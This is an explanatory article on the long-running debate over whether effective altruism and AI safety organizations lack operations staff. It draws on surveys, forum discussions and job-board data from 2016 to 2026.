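# The debate over a shortage of operations staff at AI safety and effective altruism organizations

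## What did 80,000 Hours and organization leaders claim about operations staff?

Operations is the work that keeps an organization running, including hiring and paying staff, complying with the law, finding offices, putting on events, managing projects and supporting senior people. Since about 2017, people in the overlapping fields of effective altruism (EA) and AI safety have disagreed about whether too few good candidates want to do this work. EA is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good through their donations or careers. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. Many early AI safety organizations developed within or alongside EA and relied on the same donors and job applicants.

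The claim of a shortage came mainly from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that worked closely with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran effective altruism conferences. The employers it had in mind included a few small groups that studied existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), notably AI. These were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). They were small enough that losing one member of the office staff mattered. FHI, for example, had about 20 people.

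### What operations staff did

80,000 Hours' *Operations management* defines operations staff as those who "enable everyone else in the organisation to focus on their core tasks". The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, also uses this definition to label posts on the subject.

Tanya Singh's job at FHI illustrates how varied operations work could be. She joined as a temporary administrator and became executive assistant to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led the institute. As she told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism*, she worked through his email, arranged his media appearances, booked his travel, and handled recruitment and some of the website. She once spent two hours with a researcher trying and failing to install a printer on his laptop. For five or six months she was almost the only operations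 person there.

Operations work at CEA could be more like engineering. Tara Mac Aulay, who ran operations there before becoming chief executive, gave an example in *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Her team linked spreadsheets and automatic emails into a system for tracking and scoring grant applications that let CEA review about 700. She guessed that without it the staff might have managed 30, mostly from people they already knew.

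Singh's main motive for doing operations work was to free up researchers' time. Mac Aulay objected to that framing, arguing that a good operations person also makes possible projects that an organization could not otherwise attempt. The term "operations" was also loosely defined. Singh agreed that at a research institute like FHI it covers everything other than research, though she would have preferred to separate out "administration", meaning pushing forms through a system that someone else controls.

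### The surveys of 2016 and 2017

80,000 Hours first quantified the need for operations staff in August 2016, when it asked 16 organizations which roles they were looking to fill. *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (80,000 Hours, 2017) reports that ten wanted generalist researchers, seven wanted web developers, seven wanted managers and six wanted operations staff. Operations ranked fourth among the only six roles the form offered.

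The next survey, reported in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), counted people instead of organizations. Thirty-eight people filled in a questionnaire, most of them at the EA Leaders Forum, a meeting of senior staff in Oakland in August 2017. Five had no affiliation, and the rest came from 17 organizations. They picked from a list of 19 skills those that their own organization needed to attract and those they wanted to see more of in the movement as a whole.

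Operations ranked high but not first, with 10 mentions for "my org" and 13 for "EA as a whole". For their own organizations, respondents more often named generalist researchers (20), management (15), and "good calibration" and the ability to work out what is important (20). Administrators and quantitative experts also got 10 mentions each. For the movement as a whole, government and policy experts came first with 23, and four other skills also ranked above operations.

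80,000 Hours counts executive assistants and office work as operations, so one could combine the operations entry with the separate entry for administrators, assistants and office managers, which gives a stronger result. Together, the two entries have 20 mentions for "my org", as many as generalist researchers. But one respondent could tick both, so the 20 mentions may come from between 10 and 20 people.

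Some respondents expressed the need for operations staff more strongly in written comments than the counts suggested. "We desperately need top-notch operations people," one wrote. Another asked for people who would be content to stay in the same job for more than five years, because they worried that organizations were selecting too heavily for people who would rise quickly. In its write-up, 80,000 Hours highlighted the demand for operations staff, said that many organizations could not hire as many good candidates as they wanted, and promised to write more about the roles.

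### The March 2018 article

The following spring, Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda argued in 80,000 Hours' *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (since updated and retitled *Operations management*) that operations management was among the highest-impact roles in EA and existential risk organizations. They relied on the 2017 survey, including the large sums that leaders said their recent hires were worth, and on input from 12 people who had worked in operations, often in charge of it. These people came from CEA, MIRI, FHI, CSER, BERI and the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Several had done the hiring, but none represented applicants whom these organizations had turned down.

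80,000 Hours was a little generous in using the survey to show that operations ranked near the top. It lists generalist research, management, operations and administration as the four roles that leaders most often cited for their own organizations. It leaves out "good calibration" because that is not a type of role, which is reasonable in a guide to jobs. But it also leaves out quantitative experts, who had 10 mentions, the same number as operations.

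The article is better at explaining why a shortage might exist. Funding for EA organizations had risen suddenly, while hiring is slow and risky and a team takes years to build. Five people can get by with few systems, but a team of more than 30 needs reliable budgeting, contracts, payroll and hiring, and many organizations were starting to make that transition at once. More money also made the time of senior managers and grantmakers more valuable, which raised the value of anyone who could take over some of their work.

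The community itself also contributed to the shortage. EA attracted researchers, philosophers and software engineers more readily than people who like building systems. Operations staff got little recognition because colleagues noticed only their mistakes. People with the skill often did not know it was unusual. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said that basically everyone he knew who was good at the role did not see why others thought it was special. Caitlin Elizondo of CEA suggested this was because schools constantly compare children on academic ability, but hardly anyone grows up being ranked on operations. Todd and Duda also cited a belief that most operations staff had to share the movement's goals, which narrowed the pool further.

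Pay also contributed to the shortage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER pointed out that a project manager at a university needs much the same skills as one in business, but is paid on a fixed university salary scale. 80,000 Hours agreed that operations salaries should rise. Where an employer cannot raise them, "shortage" means that too few suitable people will take the job at the salary offered, even if enough of them exist.

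How long the shortage would last depended on its causes. If a burst of funding had outpaced hiring, the shortage should have eased within a few years as organizations caught up. Low status, fixed pay and a membership of philosophers and programmers would take much longer to change. Singh expected the shortage to be temporary. In a 2017 conference talk, she had called operations a crucial focus area because of a "dearth" of operations people. The shortage she described to Wiblin and Harris was also narrower than the article's title suggested. She said young people who were unsure what to do were willing to try operations, but a veteran with 25 years in industry was not going to quit and join a tiny institute, even though the institute could have used the experience.

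### The surveys of 2018 and 2019

Three months after the article, 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders again, and this time operations got the most mentions overall. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports answers from 37 people, again mostly at the Leaders Forum, with a response rate of about two-thirds, compared with 86% the year before. Respondents could pick up to six types of talent that they would need more of over the next five years. Operations got 41 mentions in total, with 20 for "my org", level with management, and 21 for "EA as a whole", second to policy experts.

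| Skill | 2016: organizations hiring (of 16) | 2017: my org / EA as a whole | 2018: my org / EA as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist researchers | 10 | 20 / 13 | 19 / 14 |
| Management | 7 | 15 / 18 | 20 / 17 |
| Operations | 6 | 10 / 13 | 20 / 21 |
| Administrators, assistants, office managers | 5 | 10 / 6 | 8 / 6 |
| Government and policy experts | not an option | 6 / 23 | 7 / 23 |
| Web developers | 7 | 8 / 0 | 6 / 0 |

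Operations also rose as a share of all "my org" mentions, from about 6% in 2017 to about 11% in 2018, so the doubling is not just a result of people ticking more boxes. But the 2018 list of answers dropped "good calibration", one of the two most popular answers of 2017, and added several others, including entrepreneurship and emotional intelligence.

In 2019 CEA and 80,000 Hours repeated the 2018 question. Thirty-three of the 56 recipients answered, and operations ranked sixth overall. According to Rethink Charity (2019), operations accounted for 8.9% of the answers about respondents' own organizations, just behind generalist researchers at 9.4%. For EA as a whole, policy (12.9%) and management (12.3%) were well ahead of operations.

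So across four years operations was always among the things these employers wanted, and it led the list once.

### From a stated need to a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the resource whose scarcity most limits what an organization or a field can do. The surveys measured this only loosely, because an employer that expects to grow can truthfully report needing more operations staff over the next five years even if every vacancy draws excellent applicants. 80,000 Hours did not ask in these rankings how long posts stayed empty or how often a search failed. Some respondents evidently did consider supply, though. Philosophers ranked last or joint last in both 2017 and 2018, which 80,000 Hours attributed to a glut of them in the community rather than a lack of use for them.

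In July 2018 Robert Wiblin listed many open operations jobs, including a project manager at BERI and a workshop lead at the Center for Applied Rationality. Singh expected FHI and its neighbour, the Global Priorities Institute, to add three to five operations posts that year. These openings are good evidence of demand but weaker evidence that candidates were scarce, since at least one senior post on Wiblin's list, director of operations at Open Philanthropy, had just gone to someone from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

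The repeated surveys also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. They drew on largely the same organizations, and 80,000 Hours emailed the previous year's participants to fill gaps in the 2018 survey. Some organizations had several respondents. In 2017, five worked at Open Philanthropy, and three each at FHI, CEA and 80,000 Hours itself. If all three FHI respondents chose operations because of the same vacancy, one need would have been counted three times. The 2016 survey avoided this by taking one answer per organization. In addition, an article calling operations one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks had been out for three months by the June 2018 survey. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its earlier results might have primed answers to a different question in that survey, about the monetary value of hires. The article could likewise have primed answers about operations, which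 ranked first only in that year.

The survey results also depend on who was sampled. When 80,000 Hours (2017) announced the results on the EA Forum, one respondent replied with a count of the sample by cause: about 14 people from organizations that served the movement itself, 12.5 from those focused on the far future, 3 from global poverty and 1.5 from animal welfare. 80,000 Hours answered that it had looked for organizations that EA members had founded or now led, and had listed them openly. The complaint was about the ranking of causes, but the choice of sample also affects the findings on operations. The sample left out the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets and which Wiblin, talking to Mac Aulay, called basically all operations. The surveys therefore describe research and community-building groups. They are imprecise even for AI safety, because only eight of the 38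 respondents in 2017 came from MIRI, FHI, CSER, AI Impacts and DeepMind together, and 80,000 Hours did not publish their answers separately.

"Operations" covers jobs as different as chief operating officer, events manager and bookkeeper, so an employer who ticks that box does not reveal which of them it lacks. This made the advice hard to act on. Ljønes, of the national group EA Norway, introduced a series of posts on the operations gap by saying that it was still unclear what the gap meant for people trying to fill it.

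The EA Survey, an annual questionnaire for members of the movement, is the closest thing to a check on these claims using data on supply. Rethink Charity reports that in 2019, 1,206 members listed the fields in which they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. Of these, 131 (10.9%) listed operations, fewer than management (17.7%) and far fewer than software engineering (27.2%), but more than government and policy (9.8%), machine learning (8.5%) or generalist research (6.3%). By these figures, operations experience was not unusually rare among the skills that leaders wanted, and Rethink Charity did not include it among those that members had neglected relative to leaders' priorities.

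But fewer than 131 people were available for hire. Of the 296 members who had already worked at an EA organization, 24% reported operations experience. That is at most about 70 people, which leaves about 60 others with operations experience, who lived in several countries and were not all looking for a job. Assuming that the skills of existing staff reflect what the organizations need, Rethink Charity suggested that the people trying to get jobs there were short of operations and management experience.

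Neither reading is well supported. The survey reaches mainly people who follow EA media, and the *EA Survey 2019 Series* (2019) warns that nobody has a representative list of the movement's members. Experience is also not quite what the employers said they wanted. 80,000 Hours says a background in operations is useful but not required, because a capable person with the right habits of mind can learn the specifics fairly quickly. On that view, many of the software engineers and managers in the survey were potential operations staff, and three years in an operations job did not show that someone was good at it.

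## Had the gap closed, or was it never there?

Between 2019 and 2022, people doubted the operations shortage for different reasons. Some thought employers had since filled the gap. Others had never had trouble hiring operations staff, so they thought the shortage was limited to particular organizations. A few agreed that organizations lacked people but thought "operations" was a poor name for what they lacked.

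### What 80,000 Hours meant by a talent gap

In April 2019, 80,000 Hours put a warning at the top of its 2018 survey of leaders. It wrote that its use of the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion, that the page might mislead anyone who read it alone, and that naming the specific skills a problem needs is much more useful. It added the same warning to the article in which it had first promoted the phrase, Todd's *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015).

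The warning cited 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, a list of corrections from the previous November. The article defined a talent gap as a lack of people with a particular set of skills. The more exact the requirement, the harder the job is to fill and the fewer people can help. Operations was still on the list of needs for AI, but 80,000 Hours wanted people who also understood the long-term issues around AI, especially those able to run an academic institute or a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff, which few recent graduates could do.

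A bottleneck did not make jobs easy to get. 80,000 Hours put the usual acceptance rate at 1–10% of applicants, so an employer that accepted three times the usual share would still reject at least 70%. Higher pay would not always fix a bottleneck, either. If an employer with ten equally paid staff raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract an eleventh, its payroll rises by about twice the old salary.

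80,000 Hours also gave a definition that it and other organizations sometimes used. An organization is talent constrained if someone who could take an important job there would typically contribute more to the organization by taking it than by earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in a footnote that this definition has a flaw, which matters for operations. Good candidates for chief operating officer could earn a great deal elsewhere, while good community organizers usually could not, so an organization looking for a chief operating officer would seem less constrained than one looking for a community organizer, even if both hires were worth the same to their employers.

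The last correction was that bottlenecks can change quickly. 80,000 Hours had recently seen some jobs, which it did not identify, go from hard to fill to attracting so many good applicants that employers could not tell which were best. Eight months earlier, it had called operations one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks.

By then some applicants had lost a lot of time to the confusion. In early 2019 a pseudonymous applicant published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an account of 20 applications that produced no offers. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, or perhaps twice that including the time spent finding and choosing jobs. Employers paid for some of that time in four cases.

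The post is about EA jobs in general, and many of the 20 were in research or grantmaking. But at least six of the 17 applications that the applicant saw through were for operations work or something close to it:

- chief of staff to the philosopher Will MacAskill
- operations specialist at CEA
- two academic project manager posts at FHI and one at CSER
- head of research operations at the Global Priorities Institute

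These six took about 95 hours, and the applicant reached the final stage in four of them. One person's results cannot show how competitive such jobs were, and the applicant suspected that people with experience outside research and hospitals might do better. Still, someone who reached the final stage four times without an offer was probably losing to other good candidates, unless the employers left the posts unfilled.

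Koehler (2019), in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*, suggested that 80,000 Hours might have added to applicants' frustration in several ways. Koehler was on contract to the charity and about to join it, but was giving a personal view. The November corrections came only after the confusion was widespread, and helped less than 80,000 Hours might have hoped. The charity had also shifted its focus to mid-career and senior jobs, which may have discouraged readers just starting out.

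One of those readers, an undergraduate, replied that they had felt shut out of every "priority path", 80,000 Hours' label for the careers it recommended most strongly, until they came across operations management. The student asked how competitive the jobs were and whether the bottleneck would still exist in five or ten years. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's four most recently hired operations associates had impressive but not intimidating backgrounds, and wanted to know how many people had applied. Outsiders could not judge how scarce candidates were without that number.

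### The 2020 note

80,000 Hours partly answered the student in 2020, in a note at the top of its operations article. It wrote that more people in EA had become interested in operations because of the article and "other efforts". (CEA, for example, had run an event in spring 2018 for people interested in the work.) Hiring people who were not already active in the movement had also come to seem easier. Several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, leaving fewer openings and more competition for each.

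80,000 Hours concluded that the need was "somewhat less" than in 2018. It expected some need to persist as the community grew and still considered operations a promising career. The note therefore suggests that the gap had narrowed, but not that it had disappeared.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from more applicants and how much from fewer vacancies, since either would make each job more competitive. 80,000 Hours gave no figures for applications or vacancies that would separate the two. If the shortage eased only because organizations had finished a round of expansion, it could return with the next one, even if no one lost interest in operations work.

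80,000 Hours also removed operations from its list of priority paths, which seemed more significant than it was. It later explained that the list already included working at EA organizations, which covered operations. It considered research jobs at those organizations a big bottleneck too, and did not list them separately either. But readers could not see this reasoning. One person with an operations background who hoped to move into EA mid-career found the 2020 note somewhat disappointing.

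By January 2021 people in EA had largely stopped discussing the subject. In *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, Nathan (2021), who had worked full time in operations for a year, gave three likely reasons: organizations had managed to hire from outside the community, people inside it were generally uninterested in the jobs or unqualified for them, and there were only a few such jobs a year, too few to justify constant discussion among more than 10,000 people.

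Only the first of these suggests that the gap had closed, and that outsiders had filled it. The second implies that operations skills were as scarce within EA as before. The third would have been equally true in 2018, because a few vacancies can matter enormously to the organizations that have them and still be a poor basis for thousands of people's career plans. Nathan did not think the shortage was over, because many people in EA who could excel at operations had other things they did better or enjoyed more, and they might wrongly assume that plenty of others would take the jobs. Nathan still advised applicants to have a backup.

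### The argument of January 2022

In January 2022, someone who worked in policy, posting on the EA Forum as "anonymous ea", asked why operations was no longer a priority path. Senior people at three or more organizations had given the poster the impression that a lack of operations skills was holding back valuable projects, including some that had not started because nobody could run them. The poster thought the bottleneck was worse than ever.

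Abraham Rowe, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, had hired operations staff before and after the 2020 note and had never seen a bottleneck. He and several colleagues in the field had been surprised when 80,000 Hours made operations a priority. A role he advertised around 2018 drew 50 or more applications that seemed worth considering, and by 2022 his operations roles regularly drew over 100. He estimated that the number of highly skilled candidates in each round had risen from two or three to about ten, though he warned that the figures came from two different employers.

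These are the most concrete hiring figures in the dispute. The number of strong candidates matters more than the number of applications, because many applicants may not be what the employer is looking for. Anya Hunt, a recruiting manager at Open Philanthropy, said most applicants there were not highly engaged in EA and some might not have heard of it. But even in 2018, Rowe had two or three strong candidates for one post, enough to fill it. If other employers were interviewing the same people, though, each could seem to have enough candidates while the field as a whole had too few.

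Rowe thought location probably explained why his experience differed from other people's. Both of his employers were fully remote. Office-based operations jobs were often in San Francisco or London, where the pay was low for the cost of living and technical jobs paid much better. A remote employer could recruit anywhere, and could offer a competitive salary outside those cities without spending much more. He guessed that 80,000 Hours had originally heard about shortages from office-based organizations, or from ones with very strict requirements that staff share EA's values.

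Rowe's employers may also have had a wider pool of candidates. When another user suggested that animal advocacy groups could recruit from a large movement outside EA, Rowe agreed that this made sense, and added that Rethink Priorities attracted people interested in many causes. It had received some very good candidates who were focused on the long-term future, but perhaps not in proportion to the number of such jobs. It is therefore unclear whether an AI safety group would have done as well simply by going remote. Rowe thought most of the organizations named in the discussion as struggling were hiring only in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the effects of location and cause area are hard to separate.

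CarolineJ, who had worked in operations for two years at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, saw a very high need for operations staff. CarolineJ rated the need for different roles on a scale from 0 (too many people) to 10 (an organization would pay a $20,000 bonus just to hire someone).

| Role | Need (0–10) | CarolineJ's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant or chief of staff | 9 | Must understand a leader's thinking closely and accept working behind the scenes, including on administration |
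| Manager | 8 | Growing organizations need a layer between project managers and the chief operating officer |
| Chief operating officer | 7 | Hard to find, but existing operations staff can grow into the role quickly |
| Project manager | 7 | In short supply but not yet dire; a graduate can get there after two years of junior work |
| Junior project manager | 5 | Plenty of brilliant students are eager to help |

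A chief of staff takes over some of a leader's work and decisions to free up the leader's time. The ratings are one person's intuitions, and the top of the scale was lowered from $50,000 to $20,000 after another user asked what it meant. The ranking is more informative than the numbers because it puts the shortage in jobs that need experience or unusual trust. CarolineJ also thought higher pay for assistants and chiefs of staff would bring in more qualified people, so at least part of this shortage was due to salary.

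Hunt had a wider view than either of them, because people across the community asked her employer, Open Philanthropy, for recommendations. Over the previous year they had asked her about operations more often than any other kind of role. She could easily think of more than ten organizations or projects that had recently told her they were struggling to find skilled operations people who shared their goals. She described this as a change, especially in the last year, as older organizations grew and new projects started. Hunt was also advertising jobs, since Open Philanthropy was hiring for nearly every operations function. Still, reports of failed or difficult searches from that many employers are better evidence of scarcity than a survey in which leaders list skills they would like more of.

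80,000 Hours replied that the bottleneck had probably eased a bit by early 2020 and might have worsened recently, but it wanted to survey leaders again before being sure. Because the 2018 and 2019 surveys had also shown a need, anonymous ea wondered whether early 2020 had been the exception. They also pointed out that five of the nine priority paths had "research" in their titles, while none mentioned operations.

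After reading the other answers, Rowe added a note to his own. He wrote that there was probably more unmet demand than he had suggested, and that his experience might mainly help explain why some organizations had less trouble than others. That is a fair reading of his figures, which are strong evidence against a shortage at every EA organization but little evidence about whether an office-based AI safety group in Berkeley would struggle to find a chief of staff.

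### Whether "operations" was the right word

Some of the disagreement disappeared once people said which jobs they meant. anonymous ea explained that the "severe" shortage was of people who could become executive directors of projects aimed at the long-term future. Rowe found it odd to call that operations. He argued that most operations jobs were nothing like founding or leading an organization, and that the bottleneck might be better described as a shortage of founders and executives. He readily accepted that such people were much harder to find.

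They still disagreed about junior staff. Rowe had not had trouble hiring very good ones, especially if he was willing to train them. But anonymous ea thought superb junior project managers were rare and that organizations quickly promoted the few they found. If so, a shortage of executives could begin as a shortage of exceptional juniors, even while ordinary junior jobs drew plenty of applicants.

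A commenter on a post about the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, objected to the category of "operations" because they had never seen anyone use the word consistently. People applied it to a wide range of skills that barely overlapped, often for very demanding work that they hoped somebody would do with little autonomy and for comparatively little pay. The commenter thought that organizations had concrete needs but did not all lack the same general operations skill. That made it much harder to build anything that would supply what they needed, since a course in nonprofit accounting, for example, would not help an organization that needs a chief of staff.

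The objection to the word is persuasive, and it fits 80,000 Hours' own advice to name specific skills. The vacancies were still real, but the objection raises the question of whether employers struggled to fill them because few people could do the work or because few of those who could would accept the terms.

In a 2022 post on the EA Forum, an anonymous manager with about nine years' experience blamed the shortage on the terms of the jobs. EA organizations had approached this person many times in a few months about senior jobs such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and head of special projects, but the manager had not applied for many of them. In some job descriptions, more than half of the work was setting up processes. Others presented the role as taking tasks off existing leaders so that those leaders could do the strategy. One hiring manager had more or less said that they would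 not want the new hire involved in the biggest strategic decisions, because the hire was not technical. The anonymous manager argued that people qualified for senior jobs expect to help set strategy, so these advertisements put off the candidates that employers said they could not find.

The post recommended that employers work out which skills their leadership lacked before advertising a job, state plainly if it involved basic tasks, and record who dropped out at each stage and why. Such records would have helped settle the dispute, since they could show whether suitable candidates didn't want a job or couldn't do it. The manager had weaker evidence, based on personal experience and reports from others that some of these roles had not attracted many great applicants.

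A commenter who was involved in hiring for senior operations roles disagreed with much of the post. The commenter had never seen an EA organization treat a senior role so badly, but found it easy to believe that some did. The commenter argued that important work is sometimes repetitive, having spoken to about 60 people while choosing participants for a training program, and thought it would be extremely damaging to hire someone who refused such work. Newcomers also often held strong opinions on strategy that made less sense to people who knew the organization's circumstances, so a senior hire from outside would have to accept being overruled. Employers might be promising little influence to avoid disappointing people later.

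This reply defends the terms of the job more than it denies them. An organization that needs someone who can run a team of 20, do routine work and accept limited say over strategy has good reason to expect few candidates. Calling the result a shortage of operations talent hides how much of it follows from the employer's choices.

### The return of funding

80,000 Hours eventually replaced the 2020 note. The current version of the article, *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, opens with 80,000 Hours' view that its broad points still stand and that the growth in EA funding in 2021 and 2022 means more talented operations people are needed to run and expand projects. It no longer includes the remarks about successful hiring rounds and competitive openings.

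The new note gives no hiring data either, and infers the need from the money. But the sequence fits 80,000 Hours' 2018 explanation that funding had grown faster than organizations could hire. The pressure eased once they had caught up, and by Hunt's account it rose again as they expanded. Low status and fixed university salaries hardly changed over the period, so they cannot explain that rise and fall, though they may explain why some employers had more trouble than others throughout. 80,000 Hours was again describing senior operations jobs as hard to fill by 2026, this time at fast-growing AI organizations with new philanthropic money.

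## Why do organizations report a shortage when hundreds of people apply?

By 2025, most reports of a shortage came from AI safety organizations, and they were more about chiefs of staff, program managers and recruiters than about operations staff in general. Many people applied for these jobs, but employers said few were suitable. Some rejected applicants replied that employers had defined "suitable" too narrowly.

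### What employers reported

In 2025 Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who ran AI safety organizations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes 2025) lists four kinds of people the respondents had trouble finding: great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Barnes does not say how many respondents mentioned each kind.

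*Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker it does not name. In both, organizations said they struggled most to fill senior management and operations jobs, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and director of operations. As in 2018, growth was part of the reason. One AI safety nonprofit planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

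The most specific claim about applicants came from *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, published in April 2026 by Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety careers, and Constellation, an AI safety center in Berkeley. It reported that research jobs often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often drew hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five met the core requirements: strong mission alignment, general competence and meaningful AI safety "context". Context means knowledge of AI safety and its organizations, as distinct from caring about their goals. The figures came from the two groups' experience and from anecdotes from organizations they did not name.

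"Zero to five" acceptable applicants can mean that an employer has wasted its time or that it can fill the job and still have a choice. Rowe had only two or three strong candidates for a job in 2018 but saw no bottleneck.

The figures also cover only jobs that need more context than an introductory AI safety course from BlueDot Impact would provide. Several of Barnes's respondents said that such a course, or a fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research if the candidate was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. Both reports can be true if Kairos and Constellation were describing the more demanding jobs, but then "zero to five" does not describe operations hiring in general.

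Rowe's view had shifted by November 2025, after he had helped run several dozen hiring rounds for about 15 organizations. In Good Structures' *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, he wrote that rounds for two roles, leaders and recruiters, had consistently failed to find strong candidates. A recruiter has to manage thousands of applications, weigh uncertain evidence about people, and know the field. Applicants usually had the first skill but often lacked the other two, and the best recruiters tended to leave for management or research. Because Rowe had been skeptical of a general shortage, his report of these narrower ones is more convincing than another survey of leaders would be.

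Some employers have managed to hire operations staff. 80,000 Hours made seven hires in a large hiring round in 2025, three of them for its operations team, according to its *Half-year update* (2026). But it has more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers, so it can reach far more candidates than most employers.

A small set of interviews in 2026 also had mixed results. The interviewers, two people trying to move into AI safety, approached about 20 organizations. They completed seven interviews, two with the same person, and received one written response. Several participants described difficult searches for staff. The leader of a small, established research organization said that operations hiring was not among its main problems, because it had recently filled the job through a referral. Most participants worked in governance or in field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting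 people who work on AI safety. The interviews do not show how common either experience is.

Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviewed about three years of posts on hiring and concluded that senior operators and people with deep context were scarce. But Zurek warned that most of the evidence came from a few people and organizations that publish a lot, and found no systematic data on whether the field was short of leaders.

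### What job advertisements show

80,000 Hours' job board listed 3,654 jobs in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026. It tagged each with the main skills required, and many jobs had more than one tag.

| Skill | All 3,654 jobs | 349 leadership jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 35.5% |
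| Information security | 18.7% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52.4% |
| Strategy | 12.2% (since June 2024) | 27.2% |

The operations figures are somewhat too high because the tag also covered strategy until mid-2024. A rough correction lowers operations' share of all jobs to about 15%. Even so, employers wanted operations and management skills in their leaders far more often than research skills. Finance and legal skills each appeared in only 1.2% of all jobs.

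Like the 2018 list of vacancies, these figures show demand but not scarcity. If an employer fails to hire and advertises again, the same job is counted twice. Jobs filled through personal contacts, probably including many senior ones, never appear. A skill can also be in high demand without being scarce. Research was the most advertised skill, but according to Kairos and Constellation, research jobs were the ones that attracted plenty of qualified people.

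### Why so few applicants fit

An employer can rule out almost everyone by combining requirements that are each reasonable. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, one in ten has managed a growing team, and one in ten knows AI safety well. If the two are unrelated, only three applicants meet both requirements. The real number may be lower, because people usually get management experience outside the field. 80,000 Hours points out that experienced professionals often have demanding jobs and families, which leave little time for courses and conferences. Zurek describes the choice as between "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors".

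Hundreds of applications also mean less than they used to. Some interviewees said that language models had made applications so easy to write that a large number of them no longer showed real interest. SPAR, a part-time research program run by Kairos, received 6,000 applications in one 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. In *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety*, Kairos (2026) judged that many more of them were weak, although the number of strong ones had also grown.

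How hard it is to hire depends largely on the kind of operations work. Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as program management, talent work and general coordination. They think an experienced professional without AI safety context can usually do hard ops. For soft ops, they value context over specialist expertise because the person has to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss. 80,000 Hours similarly says that more clearly defined jobs require less context. An organization can therefore hire an accountant easily but still search for months for a chief of staff.

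Referrals make the shortage look different to employers and applicants. The organizers of a 2026 panel, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, wrote that people get hired mostly through referrals and familiarity with the field. Most interviewees also described personal connections as the usual route. An employer with good contacts may fill a job without advertising it, and then has no shortage to report. If an employer's contacts don't produce a candidate, it advertises the job, receives hundreds of applications from strangers and finds few it trusts. Applicants without contacts see only the advertised jobs, where competition is worst.

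Employers rely on referrals partly because a manager's good decisions, unlike a researcher's published work, are mostly invisible to outsiders. 80,000 Hours describes a "chicken and egg" problem in which recruiters want evidence that a candidate makes good strategic decisions in AI safety, but people outside the field have few chances to produce it.

### Whether staff need to share the mission

The requirement that operations staff share an organization's goals is older than the current dispute. In 2018, 80,000 Hours argued that hiring people from the private sector who did not care much about EA usually failed, except in some areas such as accounting and legal advice. Some of the people it interviewed thought fit with EA was less important than 80,000 Hours did, but all considered it useful.

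Its main argument was that operations work requires judgment. Operations staff decide how much legal risk to take over a visa, whether a professional accountant is worth the money, and how to design a fair hiring process. These decisions involve trade-offs, such as frugality against speed, and a manager can give more freedom to someone who already understands how the organization weighs them.

80,000 Hours also argued that people less interested in EA were much more likely to leave, and that hiring and training replacements could take years. EA organizations expected staff to make rough numerical estimates, state how confident they were and criticize colleagues directly, and newcomers who did not communicate this way struggled to get their recommendations accepted.

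The claim about people leaving is the easiest to test, but 80,000 Hours gave no figures for it. It did say that outsiders were more likely to succeed in work with clear steps, in temporary or remote jobs, and at larger organizations with more managers. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, regularly hired people who were less motivated by EA. But several organizations had struggled to find a good bookkeeper, even though bookkeeping has clear steps.

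Nathan later said the successful hires from outside EA gave him a reason to doubt that alignment mattered so much. Employers had hired these people partly because few in the movement had, say, several years of experience in nonprofit finance. He also argued that alignment matters less as an organization grows. Goldman Sachs can hire someone who is there for the money, but the first employee of a three-person start-up has to believe in the product.

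The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because 80,000 Hours had also said that larger organizations could absorb outsiders more easily. Nathan's examples are strongest for hard ops. He also gave a different reason to value alignment: people who care about the mission will do unglamorous work for less than a company like Google or McKinsey would pay them. That is a good reason for employers with small budgets to seek committed staff, but it does not show that other people would do the job badly.

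### How long context takes to learn

By 2026, employers were asking for knowledge of the field as well as commitment to it. 80,000 Hours explains that senior staff sometimes stand in for an organization's leaders, so they need to understand the reasons for its decisions. For example, a team that thinks AI could cause human extinction within ten years will budget differently from an ordinary nonprofit. Training someone also takes time that busy colleagues may be unwilling to spend, though some organizations have started to train new hires in their first weeks.

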